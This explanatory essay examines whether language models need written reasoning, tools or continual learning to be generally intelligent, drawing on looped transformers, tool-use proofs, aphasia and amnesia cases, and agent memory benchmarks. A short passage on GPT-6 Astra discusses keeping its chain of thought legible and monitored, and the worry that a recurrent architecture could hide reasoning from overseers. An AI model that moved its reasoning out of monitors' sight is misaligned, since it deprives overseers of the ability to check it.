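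A horizon of 37 seconds is still very short, and Inkling 2 Mini does most of its difficult reasoning in written text. Thinking Machines found that the research version's chain of thought got shorter with more passes. However, Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that Inkling matches Qwen3.8 27B on the firm's Intelligence Index but uses about 152,000 output tokens per task, compared with Qwen's 110,000. Qwen still needed about 2.8 times as much computation overall, because Inkling activates far fewer weights for each token, and this reduction in computation seems to be the main benefit at this size.

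Z.ai confirms the design of GLM-5.4 in its announcement, *GLM-5.4: Toward Generalized Coding with Our First Loop Transformer*. The aim is "a deeper network without increasing the parameter count" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). Looped models trained from scratch have tended to do worse than ordinary ones with the same training budget, so Z.ai converted its existing GLM-5 into a looped model through further training. At first the numbers inside the network grew from pass to pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike any they had trained on. Z.ai therefore added a gate that controls how much of each pass's result the network keeps.

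The controlled evidence comes from a smaller model with 30 billion weights. Maier reports that adding the loop raised its score on the AIME competition problems from 19% to 30%, and on the GPQA science questions from 48% to 56%, while its answers became between 2% and 15% shorter. The looped version had about 10% more training computation and used more computation per token, so the comparison wasn't at equal compute. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4 itself rivals models three or four times its size, but has published no benchmark scores to support this. The company also admits that the model is prone to "marathon thinking", very long stretches of written reflection and self-correction, so the loop evidently hasn't removed the need for written reasoning.

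Much less is known about GPT-6 Astra. Shortly before its release, the news site The Information reported that it was a looped transformer similar to a 2025 research design by Geiping and colleagues, and that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the written reasoning legible. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats the architecture as a rumour. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's doesn't settle whether the model is looped, because running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once.

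If the report is correct, the loop is probably modest. Raschka calls it a "tiny architectural tweak" and compares it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. Nanbeige's developers found that further passes barely helped and made training much slower. But according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with an adjustable number of passes that OpenAI has set low for now.

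Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra used about a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of coding tasks and scored slightly higher. A loop could cause that, but so could better training or a larger network. OpenAI also says that it monitors Astra's chain of thought, which implies that the model still produces one.

These models show that repeated passes inside the model can replace some written steps. They may replace more if the number of passes adjusts to the difficulty of each token, which Z.ai plans to try next. None of these models shows that a highly capable general system can do without written steps altogether.

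### Evidence from people with aphasia

Humans are the one clear case of general intelligence, and some of them reason well with very little language. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) studied three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men couldn't reliably use grammar to tell who did what to whom in a sentence such as "The lion killed the man", but they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and work out expressions with brackets, which are structured much like nested clauses. Varley and Siegal (2000) described a man with severe aphasia who could still reason about causes and about other people's mistaken beliefs.

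An adult brain can do at least some multi-step reasoning without working grammar. This is evidence against the idea that thought is simply inner speech. It also makes the success of loops less surprising, because the brain has many circuits that feed activity back to earlier stages.

The argument has several gaps when applied to language models. The men had used language for decades before they lost it, and may have needed it to learn arithmetic. The same doubt applies to LOTUS, which reasons without writing but learned from written solutions. The men also worked with numerals on paper, so they could still use written symbols even though they had lost grammar. And not all reasoning survives the loss of language. Baldo and colleagues (2005) found that stroke patients with worse language also tended to do worse at working out a hidden rule for sorting cards, though damage to neighbouring parts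 of the brain might explain some of that.

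## Calculators, code and search

The men with aphasia did their sums on paper, and most people use paper or a calculator for long sums. A language model can likewise pass part of a problem to other software. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) give an example from a model with 8 billion weights that they trained to use the programming language Python. The problem involves a polygon with *m* sides of one length and *n* sides of another, drawn inside a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. The task is to count the pairs (*m*, *n*), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon is possible.

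The model first reasoned in words and reduced the geometry to an equation with one unknown, *x*:

*m* arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π

The model had no formula for the solution, so it wrote a short program to test all 10,000 pairs. The scaffold ran the program and added the output, 940, to the context window. The model continued from that text as it would from any other and correctly answered 940. *TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole session of this kind as a repeated sequence of reasoning, tool call and output.

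The three main arguments that a general intelligence needs tools are that some computations are too long to write out, some bodies of fact are too large to store in a model's weights, and the world changes after training ends.

### Computations too long to write out

A Python loop takes a few dozen tokens to write, whether it checks ten numbers or ten million. A model that checked ten million numbers in words, at ten tokens each, would need 100 million tokens.

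Lin and Xu base a theorem on this difference. They treat two solutions as the same strategy if they carry out the same algorithm, and they call a strategy feasible if some version of it fits within a given token budget. A model with tools can choose not to use them, so it has every strategy a text-only model has. But for any budget, there is a problem size at which the algorithm no longer fits when written out in words, while the program still does. The model with tools therefore has strictly more feasible strategies.

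This result is weaker than it sounds because a problem can have more than one solution. A program can add the whole numbers from 1 to ten million with a loop, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer in one line. Even the polygon problem has a shorter solution, which is to check whether the left side of the equation is above or below π at a few values of *x*. A problem is beyond a text-only model's budget only if every solution is too long. A program's length also stays fixed only if the program can already access the data. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations, which a single line of Python can solve, but typing in the million coefficients would use up most of the saving.

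Their other proof uses an artificial problem to rule out shortcuts. The answer contains the output of a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new input. Without access to the box, a model can only guess, with a 2^(−*m*) chance of being right, or about 1 in 18 billion billion for 64 bits. Real programs are different because their steps can usually be inspected, so a model could in principle carry them out in writing, given enough time.

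*T1* (2025) argues that a model that learns from examples to judge whether *a* + *b* = *c* has to memorise much of the table of sums, unless it can call a tool that checks the sum. But a model that has learned the ordinary method of addition doesn't need the table either.

Lin and Xu also tested their claim with pass@*k*, allowing up to 256 attempts at each problem. Omni-MATH-512 is a set of 512 very hard competition problems:

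| Test | Attempts | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 1 | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 256 | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the 2025 gap at 256 attempts amounts to three problems. Omni-MATH-512 gives better evidence, with 15.4% of its problems solvable only with Python and 1.8% only without it. Python improved results by about nine points even on the problems that seemed least suited to computation. In one transcript, the model guessed from a simple case that the answer was √3, used code to try other cases, and then turned to algebra.

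The comparison is flawed, though, because the model with Python had gone through reward training, while the text-only model in these results appears to be the original Qwen3-8B. Reward training alone could explain much of the gap at one attempt, but it is a less likely explanation at 256 attempts, where Yue and colleagues found that it tends not to help. Lin and Xu also trained the model to call Python earlier, which raised its calls per problem from 1.3 to 3.3 but did not clearly change its accuracy.

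### Storing facts or looking them up

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compare learning facts with learning to look them up. They invented biographies in which each person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Recording one person takes

log₂ 7 + log₂ 16,800 + log₂ 213 + log₂ 100 ≈ 31.2 bits

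A network with *P* weights of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) possible settings, and it needs a different setting for every possible set of biographies. For *N* people, it therefore needs

*P* ≥ 31.2 × *N* / *b*

Houliston and colleagues cite evidence that language models store only about 2 bits per weight in practice, which would mean about 16 weights per person. Storing the biographies of eight billion people would then take roughly 125 billion weights. A model of that size is large but possible, so the limit is less severe than the phrase "provable benefits" might suggest.

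A model that looks up facts doesn't need to get larger as the number of facts grows. If a user asks where Thierry de Sienne was born, the model writes a request for that person's birthplace, a database returns "Germany", and the model puts the word into a sentence. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can do this for any number of people. It only has to recognise which attribute the user wants and copy the name into the request. An induction head can do the copying.

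They then trained small transformers on both methods. Models that memorised needed about eight more weights for each extra fact. Models with a database needed more weights only up to about 1,000 facts. With fewer facts than that, they tended to memorise the answers despite having the database, and did badly when given a new one. With more facts, they learned a general method of querying the database, which also worked on new databases.

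Whether a model memorises facts or looks them up also affects its other abilities. Houliston and colleagues taught up to 50,000 of the invented facts to pretrained models with between 135 million and 8 billion weights. Memorising the facts lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible way to continue a passage, and the smaller models' scores fell most. Learning to use the database left the scores almost unchanged and took fewer than 20 training steps once the set of facts was large enough. However, a model that uses the database must make an extra request for every answer.

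These facts were random, so knowing one didn't help with another. When Houliston and colleagues made members of the same family share an address and an occupation, memorising took fewer weights. Real knowledge has far more regularities. Their results are good evidence that looking up a long list of arbitrary facts is more efficient than memorising it, but they don't show that a general intelligence has to know such a list.

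Developers can also build lookup into pretraining. In *Pre-Training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left the looked-up facts out of the training loss, so training did not reward the model for memorising them. These models were competitive with much larger ones on standard benchmarks.

Enlarging the store of text that a model can search soon adds little benefit. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reports experiments with models of up to 3 billion weights that could retrieve passages from such a store. With one token of stored text per weight, the models typically got 91% of the largest gain observed. Passages that a model had already seen in pretraining gave between 72% and 92% as much benefit as new ones. Retrieval therefore seems to help both by supplying material the model only partly remembers and by supplying facts it never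 had.

### A world that changes

Xu and colleagues give weather enquiries and restaurant bookings as examples of requests that a language model can't handle alone. More weights or a longer chain of thought wouldn't help, because tonight's weather wasn't in the training data. Lin and Xu also apply their random-oracle argument to search, arguing that the more unpredictable information a search result contains, the less likely a model is to guess it.

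This is the best of the three arguments because it doesn't depend on the model's size or token budget. It shows a need for some source of current information and, for the booking, some way to act. A search engine is one such source, but a user could also type in the forecast.

### A language model as a universal computer

Tools can also change what a system can compute in principle. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a controller with a fixed number of states, and it reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can run any program that any computer can run. A language model with fixed weights, a limited context window and no randomness can't do this alone, because it can receive only a finite number of different inputs.

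Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that adding an unlimited memory is enough. The proof uses Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, as the controller of a known universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each state has its own prompt. In every cycle, the software fetches the current prompt, inserts the symbol from the current tape position and sends the result to the model. If the machine is in state A and reads 0, the model must reply with text that means "write 0, move right, go to state B". If it reads 1, the reply must mean "write 1, move right, stay in state A". The software makes these changes and starts the next cycle. Schuurmans limited the software to simple pattern matching so that it couldn't be doing the real computing.

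Only 29 different prompts can arise. Schuurmans tried them all and the model answered each one correctly, so the system can run a computation of any length.

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) replaced the separate memory with the text itself, used as a queue. The model reads a few symbols at the front, adds its output to the end, and moves forward by one symbol. Sometimes it adds two symbols, which allows the queue to grow. They showed that 2,027 rules of this kind are enough for a universal computer, and that a single prompt made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly.

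They call this "extended" autoregressive generation. Ordinary generation puts each new token directly after the text the model has just read, but here a very long stretch of text may separate them. The queue can also grow far beyond the context window, so something outside the network still has to store it.

*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows which tools make this kind of difference. A recurrent model can replicate any tool that has a limited number of internal states, such as an eight-digit calculator, by adding a few bits to its own memory. It can't replicate an unlimited tape this way, and adding one makes the model universal, meaning that it can run any algorithm. For example, a machine without tools needs about a million states to check whether two 20-bit strings match, and the number doubles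 with each extra bit. With a tape, one small controller can check strings of any length. These results concern what a model could compute, and they don't show that training would find the method.

Universality implies very little about competence. The 15-state machine is universal by itself, but nobody would call it intelligent. The proofs show only that a language model can follow someone else's program one small step at a time, not that it could write the program, recognise when to use it, or finish in a reasonable time. Schuurmans found the 2023 system brittle. Some other models failed, and even Flan-U-PaLM couldn't reliably follow an instruction of the form "if this, then that, else something else", so the prompts had to avoid such instructions.

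### Olympiad medals and other results without tools

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported that models using no tools had achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a version of Gemini had earned 35 of 42 points, working entirely in natural language within the 4.5-hour limit. According to The Decoder, it had no external tools or symbolic aids. Google DeepMind's systems from the year before had needed experts to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and had taken two to three days. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison, said that OpenAI's model had solved five of the six problems under the same rules as the contestants, with "no tools or internet".

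These results refute the claim that a language model needs a calculator or a proof checker to do hard mathematics. They are weaker evidence against the argument about long computations, because Olympiad problems are meant to be solved with pen and paper, so none would require checking ten million cases.

A more direct test is to train one model both with and without code. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that already writes long chains of thought. These are its average scores for a single attempt:

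| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.2% | 46.4% | 66.0% |
| Reward training, text only | 69.2% | 61.5% | 65.5% |
| Reward training with code, Lin and Xu's method | 70.6% | 63.9% | 66.1% |
| Reward training with code, Li, Xu and colleagues' method | 73.5% | 65.6% | 66.7% |

Reward training on text alone raised the AIME scores by 15 to 17 points, and the better method with code added about four more. Lin and Xu's method added only one or two points, far fewer than the 15 to 17 in their original comparison. Although the models differ, this supports the suspicion that much of the original gap came from reward training. Code was a poor substitute for long reasoning. A version that combined code with short reasoning scored 40.5% on AIME 2024, though its training had started from a less developed model.

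Tools help much more when the model lacks the facts, as with GeneGPT and its genetics databases. A model may be unable to answer a question about an obscure gene without a database, whereas the mathematics results suggest that code is useful but not necessary for problems of this length.

### A person with pencil and paper

If a system succeeds only with its tools, it isn't obvious whether the general intelligence belongs to the model or to the whole system. Lin points out that the same model can be part of very different systems, and recommends that anyone describing an ability specify which tools and software the model had. That avoids confusion, but it doesn't settle the question.

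The same question applies to people. Hardly anyone can multiply two 20-digit numbers in their head, but a patient schoolchild can do it on paper. Nobody concludes that the paper is intelligent or that the child lacks intelligence without it, because the child supplies the method and decides what to write down, while the paper only holds the digits. The Olympiad contestants also had paper, and a model's written reasoning serves much the same purpose, so "without tools" still allowed both to write out their work.

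By this standard, the model deserves most of the credit for the polygon problem, because it found the equation and decided to search, while Python did the arithmetic. If the model had found a finished solution on the web, the person who wrote that solution would have done the thinking. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. Megagon's *Does using tools make AI less reliable at reasoning* describes a study in which tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 points, yet models without tools won up to 41.5% more often in side-by-side comparisons of the reasoning. The models with tools relied on the tools' output instead of working through the problem.

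A general intelligence should also be able to use unfamiliar tools. That ability has to come from the model, not the tool, and it can be hard to acquire. When Xu and colleagues tested several systems on tools outside their training data, the best one got the calls exactly right for only 26% of instructions.

The universality proofs suggest that unlimited computation is different, because neither the model nor its outside storage is capable of it alone. A brain, like a context window, has limited capacity, so a person would need an endless supply of paper to carry out calculations of any length. A definition of general intelligence that required a model to do this without outside storage would therefore exclude people too.

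## Memory and learning after training

Today's language models also rely on outside storage to keep most of what they learn during use. An agent can save a note today and read it next month, but its weights usually stay the same in between. A person who spends that month doing a job is changed by the experience, and many critics think this is the main thing language models lack. Researchers call this ability continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after training, without losing earlier abilities.

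### Three places to keep a lesson

Suppose a coding agent spends an hour finding out that a company's tests keep failing because the database has to start first. This lesson stays in the agent's context window, its working memory, only until the session ends or the window fills up. At 50 tokens a second, a model would fill a million-token window in less than six hours.

The agent could also write "start the database before running the tests" in a file for later sessions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that separate notes are easy to revise and that the collection can grow without a larger model. But a growing collection gets harder to search. If newer notes push an old one out of the search results, the agent behaves as if it had forgotten the lesson, even though the note is still in the file. Old notes can also mislead the agent, for instance after the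 company replaces its database.

Finally, a developer could change the model's weights by training it on the episode. The model might then start the database without reading a note, and might even look for similar problems in other projects. But training takes much more computation than adding a line to a file, and a single lesson spread over billions of weights is hard to find and delete.

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, argue for combining all three. In their proposal, an agent stores new experiences outside the model right away, and occasional training later moves what is useful into the weights. They base this partly on the brain, where the hippocampus records events quickly and the cortex absorbs general knowledge more slowly. This is a position paper and does not test the design.

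### Catastrophic forgetting

When a network trains on one task after another, it tends to lose the earlier ones. Researchers described this effect in 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting. A network with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the network computes

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

A network that multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results has learned to output 2 for the inputs (1, 0), using the weights *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 0. It is then trained to output 5 for (1, 1). Its output for these inputs is initially 2, so training raises both weights equally until they reach 3.5 and 1.5, which add up to 5. But the network now outputs 3.5 for (1, 0). Weights of 2 and 3 would have produced both correct outputs, but training didn't find them because the new example contains no information about the correct output for the old one.

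One remedy, called replay, is to mix old examples with the new ones. Here it would lead the weights to 2 and 3. There would also be no conflict if the second question had the inputs (0, 1), because learning it would change only *w*₂. Large networks have more room to keep tasks apart in this way. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, wider networks forget less, and pretrained networks forget less than those trained from scratch. Much of the "forgotten" knowledge also survives in the earlier layers, and retraining the output layers can recover it. Chatbot developers also train the same weights in several stages on very different material, which wouldn't work if each stage erased the last.

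Forgetting is still a problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more, and extra training on copying cut DeltaNet's accuracy at predicting new text by more than half. Developers can test a model after each stage of training and fix what went wrong, but doing so after every conversation would be much harder. A popular workaround, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but would not turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

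Training on earlier tasks can also make a network worse at learning later ones, an effect known as loss of plasticity. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. This algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used units so that the network always has fresh ones to learn with. Its best-known tests concerned loss of plasticity, so they support Sutton's claim about forgetting only indirectly.

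### The employee who never improves

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that a language model may start out better than the average person at many tasks, but that there is no good way to give it high-level feedback, and changing its instructions doesn't improve it as it would a person. He thinks human employees are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He gives the example of a child learning the saxophone, who blows into it, listens to the result and adjusts. Reading another child's notes, however thorough, would not be an adequate substitute.

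This argument is about what a machine needs to replace a worker, so it concerns a requirement in practice. It is most convincing for skills that are hard to put into words, which may include a feel for which of a client's complaints are serious. It is less convincing for the lesson about the database, which fits in a sentence.

Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, give a more general reason for agents to keep learning after training. Under their "big world hypothesis", the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns in advance is only an approximation that it has to keep updating. Sutton even objects to the phrase "continual learning" because, he says, all learning was continual until AI researchers separated training from use.

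Sutton and Javed's premise is hard to dispute, because no training set includes next year's news or the habits of a colleague the system hasn't met. The premise implies that a general system must keep taking in information, but not that it must change its weights to do so. To show the latter, Sutton and Javed would have to show that the necessary updates are too numerous, or too unlike facts, to store as notes.

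### Can a frozen model imitate a learner?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that training a model to imitate a learner does not give it the learner's ability to keep learning. Byrnes's main example is a deep Q-network, a program that learns to play video games by trial and error. It starts by playing Breakout at random and improves through a million updates to its weights.

Suppose a developer trains a transformer to predict each move in a record of this whole process, then freezes its weights. The transformer may well play as the deep Q-network did by the end of the record. But Byrnes doubts that it would go on to discover strategies that aren't in the record, as the deep Q-network could with more practice. With its weights fixed, the transformer would have to use only the temporary numbers it computes to reproduce what millions of weight changes do in the deep Q-network.

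Another of Byrnes's thought experiments removes all linear algebra from a model's training data and puts textbooks on the subject in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not extend the subject. Eigenvectors make sense only to someone who already understands matrices, and the network would have to rebuild that understanding in a limited number of layers at every new token. On this view, notes that the model writes to itself don't help, because they only add more text that it has to understand in the same way. A human student can build on earlier notes because months of study have changed the student's brain by the time the student rereads them.

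Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has done the linear algebra experiment. A plausible reply is that a model could work out a concept slowly, write a good explanation of it, and then pick up the concept within a few layers in later forward passes. This could work because written tokens carry results from the top of the network back to the bottom. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might teach a model to write explanations that work well for it.

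The theorems on written reasoning support this reply in principle. With enough written steps, a transformer with frozen weights can carry out any polynomial-time computation, including training another neural network one multiplication at a time. Byrnes accepts that a language model can do anything in this sense but considers it unrealistic. The argument is therefore a prediction that no frozen transformer will learn deep new subjects with a feasible amount of computation, not a proof that such learning requires changing the weights.

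An agent with tools can also write an ordinary training program and run it, which takes much less computation. Byrnes would reply, correctly, that the program is then doing the learning, and the original point about imitation would stand. But someone who judges the whole system could still say that it had learned.

### Notes, long contexts and retraining

Others think existing workarounds will be enough. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* presents this case by comparing them to aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings. Long context windows, good search and well-kept notes might likewise serve the same purpose as lasting memory without working the same way. The essay also gives reasons for doubt, including that learning from context probably recombines ideas the model already has, while changing the weights could form new ones.

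Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects larger versions of current systems to become indistinguishable from human learners. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that models could transform the world even if they never gained continual learning. That may well be true, but it would not settle whether they were generally intelligent.

Developers can also retrain a model periodically on what its users and agents have done. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has updated its Composer model from real use as often as every five hours. In a related method, context distillation, a developer trains a model to give the same predictions without a document as it gave with the document in its context window. This stores what the model learned from the document in its weights. Notes could hold new information for the hours or days until the next update,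 so note-taking and retraining work well together.

Periodic retraining suits lessons that apply to many users. It is less suited to one company's private procedures, because the provider would need a separate version of the model for each customer. Retraining also requires someone to decide which experiences are worth learning from. Conversations rarely come with a reliable score of how well the model did, and a model that trained on all of them could learn its users' mistakes.

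Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Anthropic gains from such optimism, and the publication Transformer quotes Amodei's remark without the evidence.

### What a man with amnesia could still do

People often compare a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories. The best-known patient was Henry Molaison (H.M.). In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon treating his epilepsy removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. For the rest of his life, he forgot new people and events soon after his attention moved elsewhere. Yet his measured IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 in 1955.

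An adult can therefore score normally on an intelligence test without forming new lasting memories of events. But the questions on such a test take minutes, and H.M. could answer them with language, knowledge and habits of thought from the first 27 years of his life, much as a language model relies on what it learned in training. His case doesn't show whether a mind could become intelligent without lasting memory. An IQ test also doesn't measure whether someone can learn a profession, and H.M. depended on other people's care until he died.

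H.M. could still learn skills through practice, which people who compare him to a language model tend to miss. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having done the task before, so practice was still changing his brain. A language model with a notes file, by contrast, can keep a perfect record of every practice session, but its weights don't improve with practice.

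H.M. is thus a good counterexample to the claim that normal reasoning requires new memories of events, but his case is weak evidence against the claim that general intelligence requires lasting change inside the system, because his brain still underwent some lasting change.

### Do agents improve with experience?

Four benchmarks from 2026 test how well agents use past experience. All the systems tested kept their weights fixed, so the results apply to memory held in contexts and notes. None included a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

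*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on sequences of related problems in six fields. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables have cryptic names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those it doesn't need. An agent that remembers what the names mean should need fewer queries as it goes on. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

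A strong model could score well on such problems without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues also run each system on every problem from a fresh start. They then calculate

Gain = (score with experience − score from a fresh start) / (maximum score − score from a fresh start)

If an agent averages 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. The best system did about this well:

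| What the system keeps | Model | Average gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation, in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| The conversation, shortened as it grows (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| A notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| The whole conversation, in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
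| Extracted memories, with the ten most relevant retrieved (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| A "playbook" revised after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| A notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the conversation in context works better than systems designed for memory. This is true of the notepads and ACE, but Mem0 gained as much as plain context with the same model and at the same cost. The test also suits plain context because each run has only tens of problems. An agent that worked for a year would produce far more text than any context window could hold, so it would have to select what to keep.

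Even the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often kept mistaken early beliefs after feedback contradicted them. In a task on disease outbreaks, spurious patterns misled every system, and none found the structure the studies shared.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, made a similar comparison for machine-learning research. An agent had 30 minutes to build the best model it could for a dataset, then went on to a related problem. One copy of the agent kept its conversation, files and code throughout, and another started afresh on each problem. They measured the final result and also the average, over the 30 minutes, of the best score reached so far. Suppose two agents score zero until one finds a solution worth 80 points after 6 minutes and the other finds an equally good one after 15. If neither improves on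 its solution, their averages are 64 and 40.

| Agent | Advantage of keeping experience, average over the session | Advantage in the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience helped all five agents find good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better ones. On average, experience gave the agents a lead of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the session and 1.2 points at the deadline. Practised human researchers also work faster, so the early lead counts as learning. But much of it came from producing a first working solution sooner, which an agent can do by reusing old code.

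Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of an agent's notes mattered. Some agents got summaries of their own earlier experiments on energy data, others got summaries from an unrelated series of problems, and others got none. Relevant notes gave three of the four agents a better first solution than unrelated notes did, but slowed the rest of their search. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated notes improved the final result over no notes by similar amounts. In one case, very specific notes led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of model. Most comparisons used only one pair of runs each, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

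*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents learn general lessons from solved problems. In one test, an agent can ask 20 questions to uncover the hidden explanation of a strange story. The paper compares the agent's score on a story with no preparation to its score after six other stories with full solutions. Qwen 3.6 Plus improved from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. The other four models' scores changed by between −3.8 and +5.9 points, which could have been due to chance.

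In another test, models received a computing problem with its solution, then the same problem with new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new cases when it was given an explanation and working code, but only 6% when it was given just the answer to the first problem. GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34%, respectively. The models were much better at following a method than at working one out from a result. This is mainly a finding about in-context learning, because the explanation and code, or the answer, were still in the context window when the models attempted the new cases.

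In a third test, agents ran a simulated vending business for a year. The model made each decision in a new request, which contained the current state of the business and summaries of up to eight recent steps. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1 still completed the year in all five runs, with average profits above $2,800. A model can evidently manage a long job with little memory of its own when the stock and cash of the business preserve the effects of earlier decisions.

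The largest of the four benchmarks is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), with 120 professional tasks that each consist of five linked assignments. In one task, an agent helps a chip company decide which fixes it needs from a newer version of a processor design, then must reuse its findings to diagnose a bug, patch the design, get security approval and write a notice for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and passing requires satisfying every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. Even with feedback and a second attempt, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed only 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

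These figures don't establish a failure to learn. An agent that learns nothing and has a 75% chance of passing any assignment it reaches would finish 0.75⁵, or 23.7%, of the tasks. It would pass 45.8% of all the assignments, counting those it never reached as failures. Opus 5's results were almost exactly the same. Separating learning from general competence would require the comparison with a fresh start that Asawa and Qin's teams made, which *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges it lacks.

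Its results do show how much the harness matters. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in one called OpenClaw. Better memory could explain some of that difference, but the harnesses differ in other ways too.

### Weights that change in use

Titans, a design Google researchers published at the end of 2024, is one of the best-known attempts to let a model change its weights during use. It adds a small memory network that learns by gradient descent as the model processes input. DeltaNet's table learns the same way, but a network of several layers can store more complicated relationships than a table.

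For each new key *k*ₜ and value *v*ₜ, the memory network *M* first tries to produce the value from the key. The size of its error measures how surprising the new material is:

Errorₜ = ‖*M*(*k*ₜ) − *v*ₜ‖²

The model then changes the memory's weights in two steps:

*S*ₜ = *η*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − *θ*ₜ × (gradient of Errorₜ)

*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*ₜ)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

*S* is a running record of surprise, so one surprising event also makes the model store more of what comes just after it. The factor *θ* controls how strongly the model learns from the current material, *η* controls how long a surprise keeps its effect, and *α* makes old memories fade. With *α* fixed at 0.01, a stored change would shrink to about 37% of its size after 100 updates. The model learns during ordinary training how to set these factors as it reads, and the rest of its weights stay fixed in use.

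*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that a version of Titans fine-tuned for the task combined facts scattered through a million-token text with more than 90% accuracy. Titans' memory stays the same size however long the text is, unlike attention's store of keys and values, which grows with the text.

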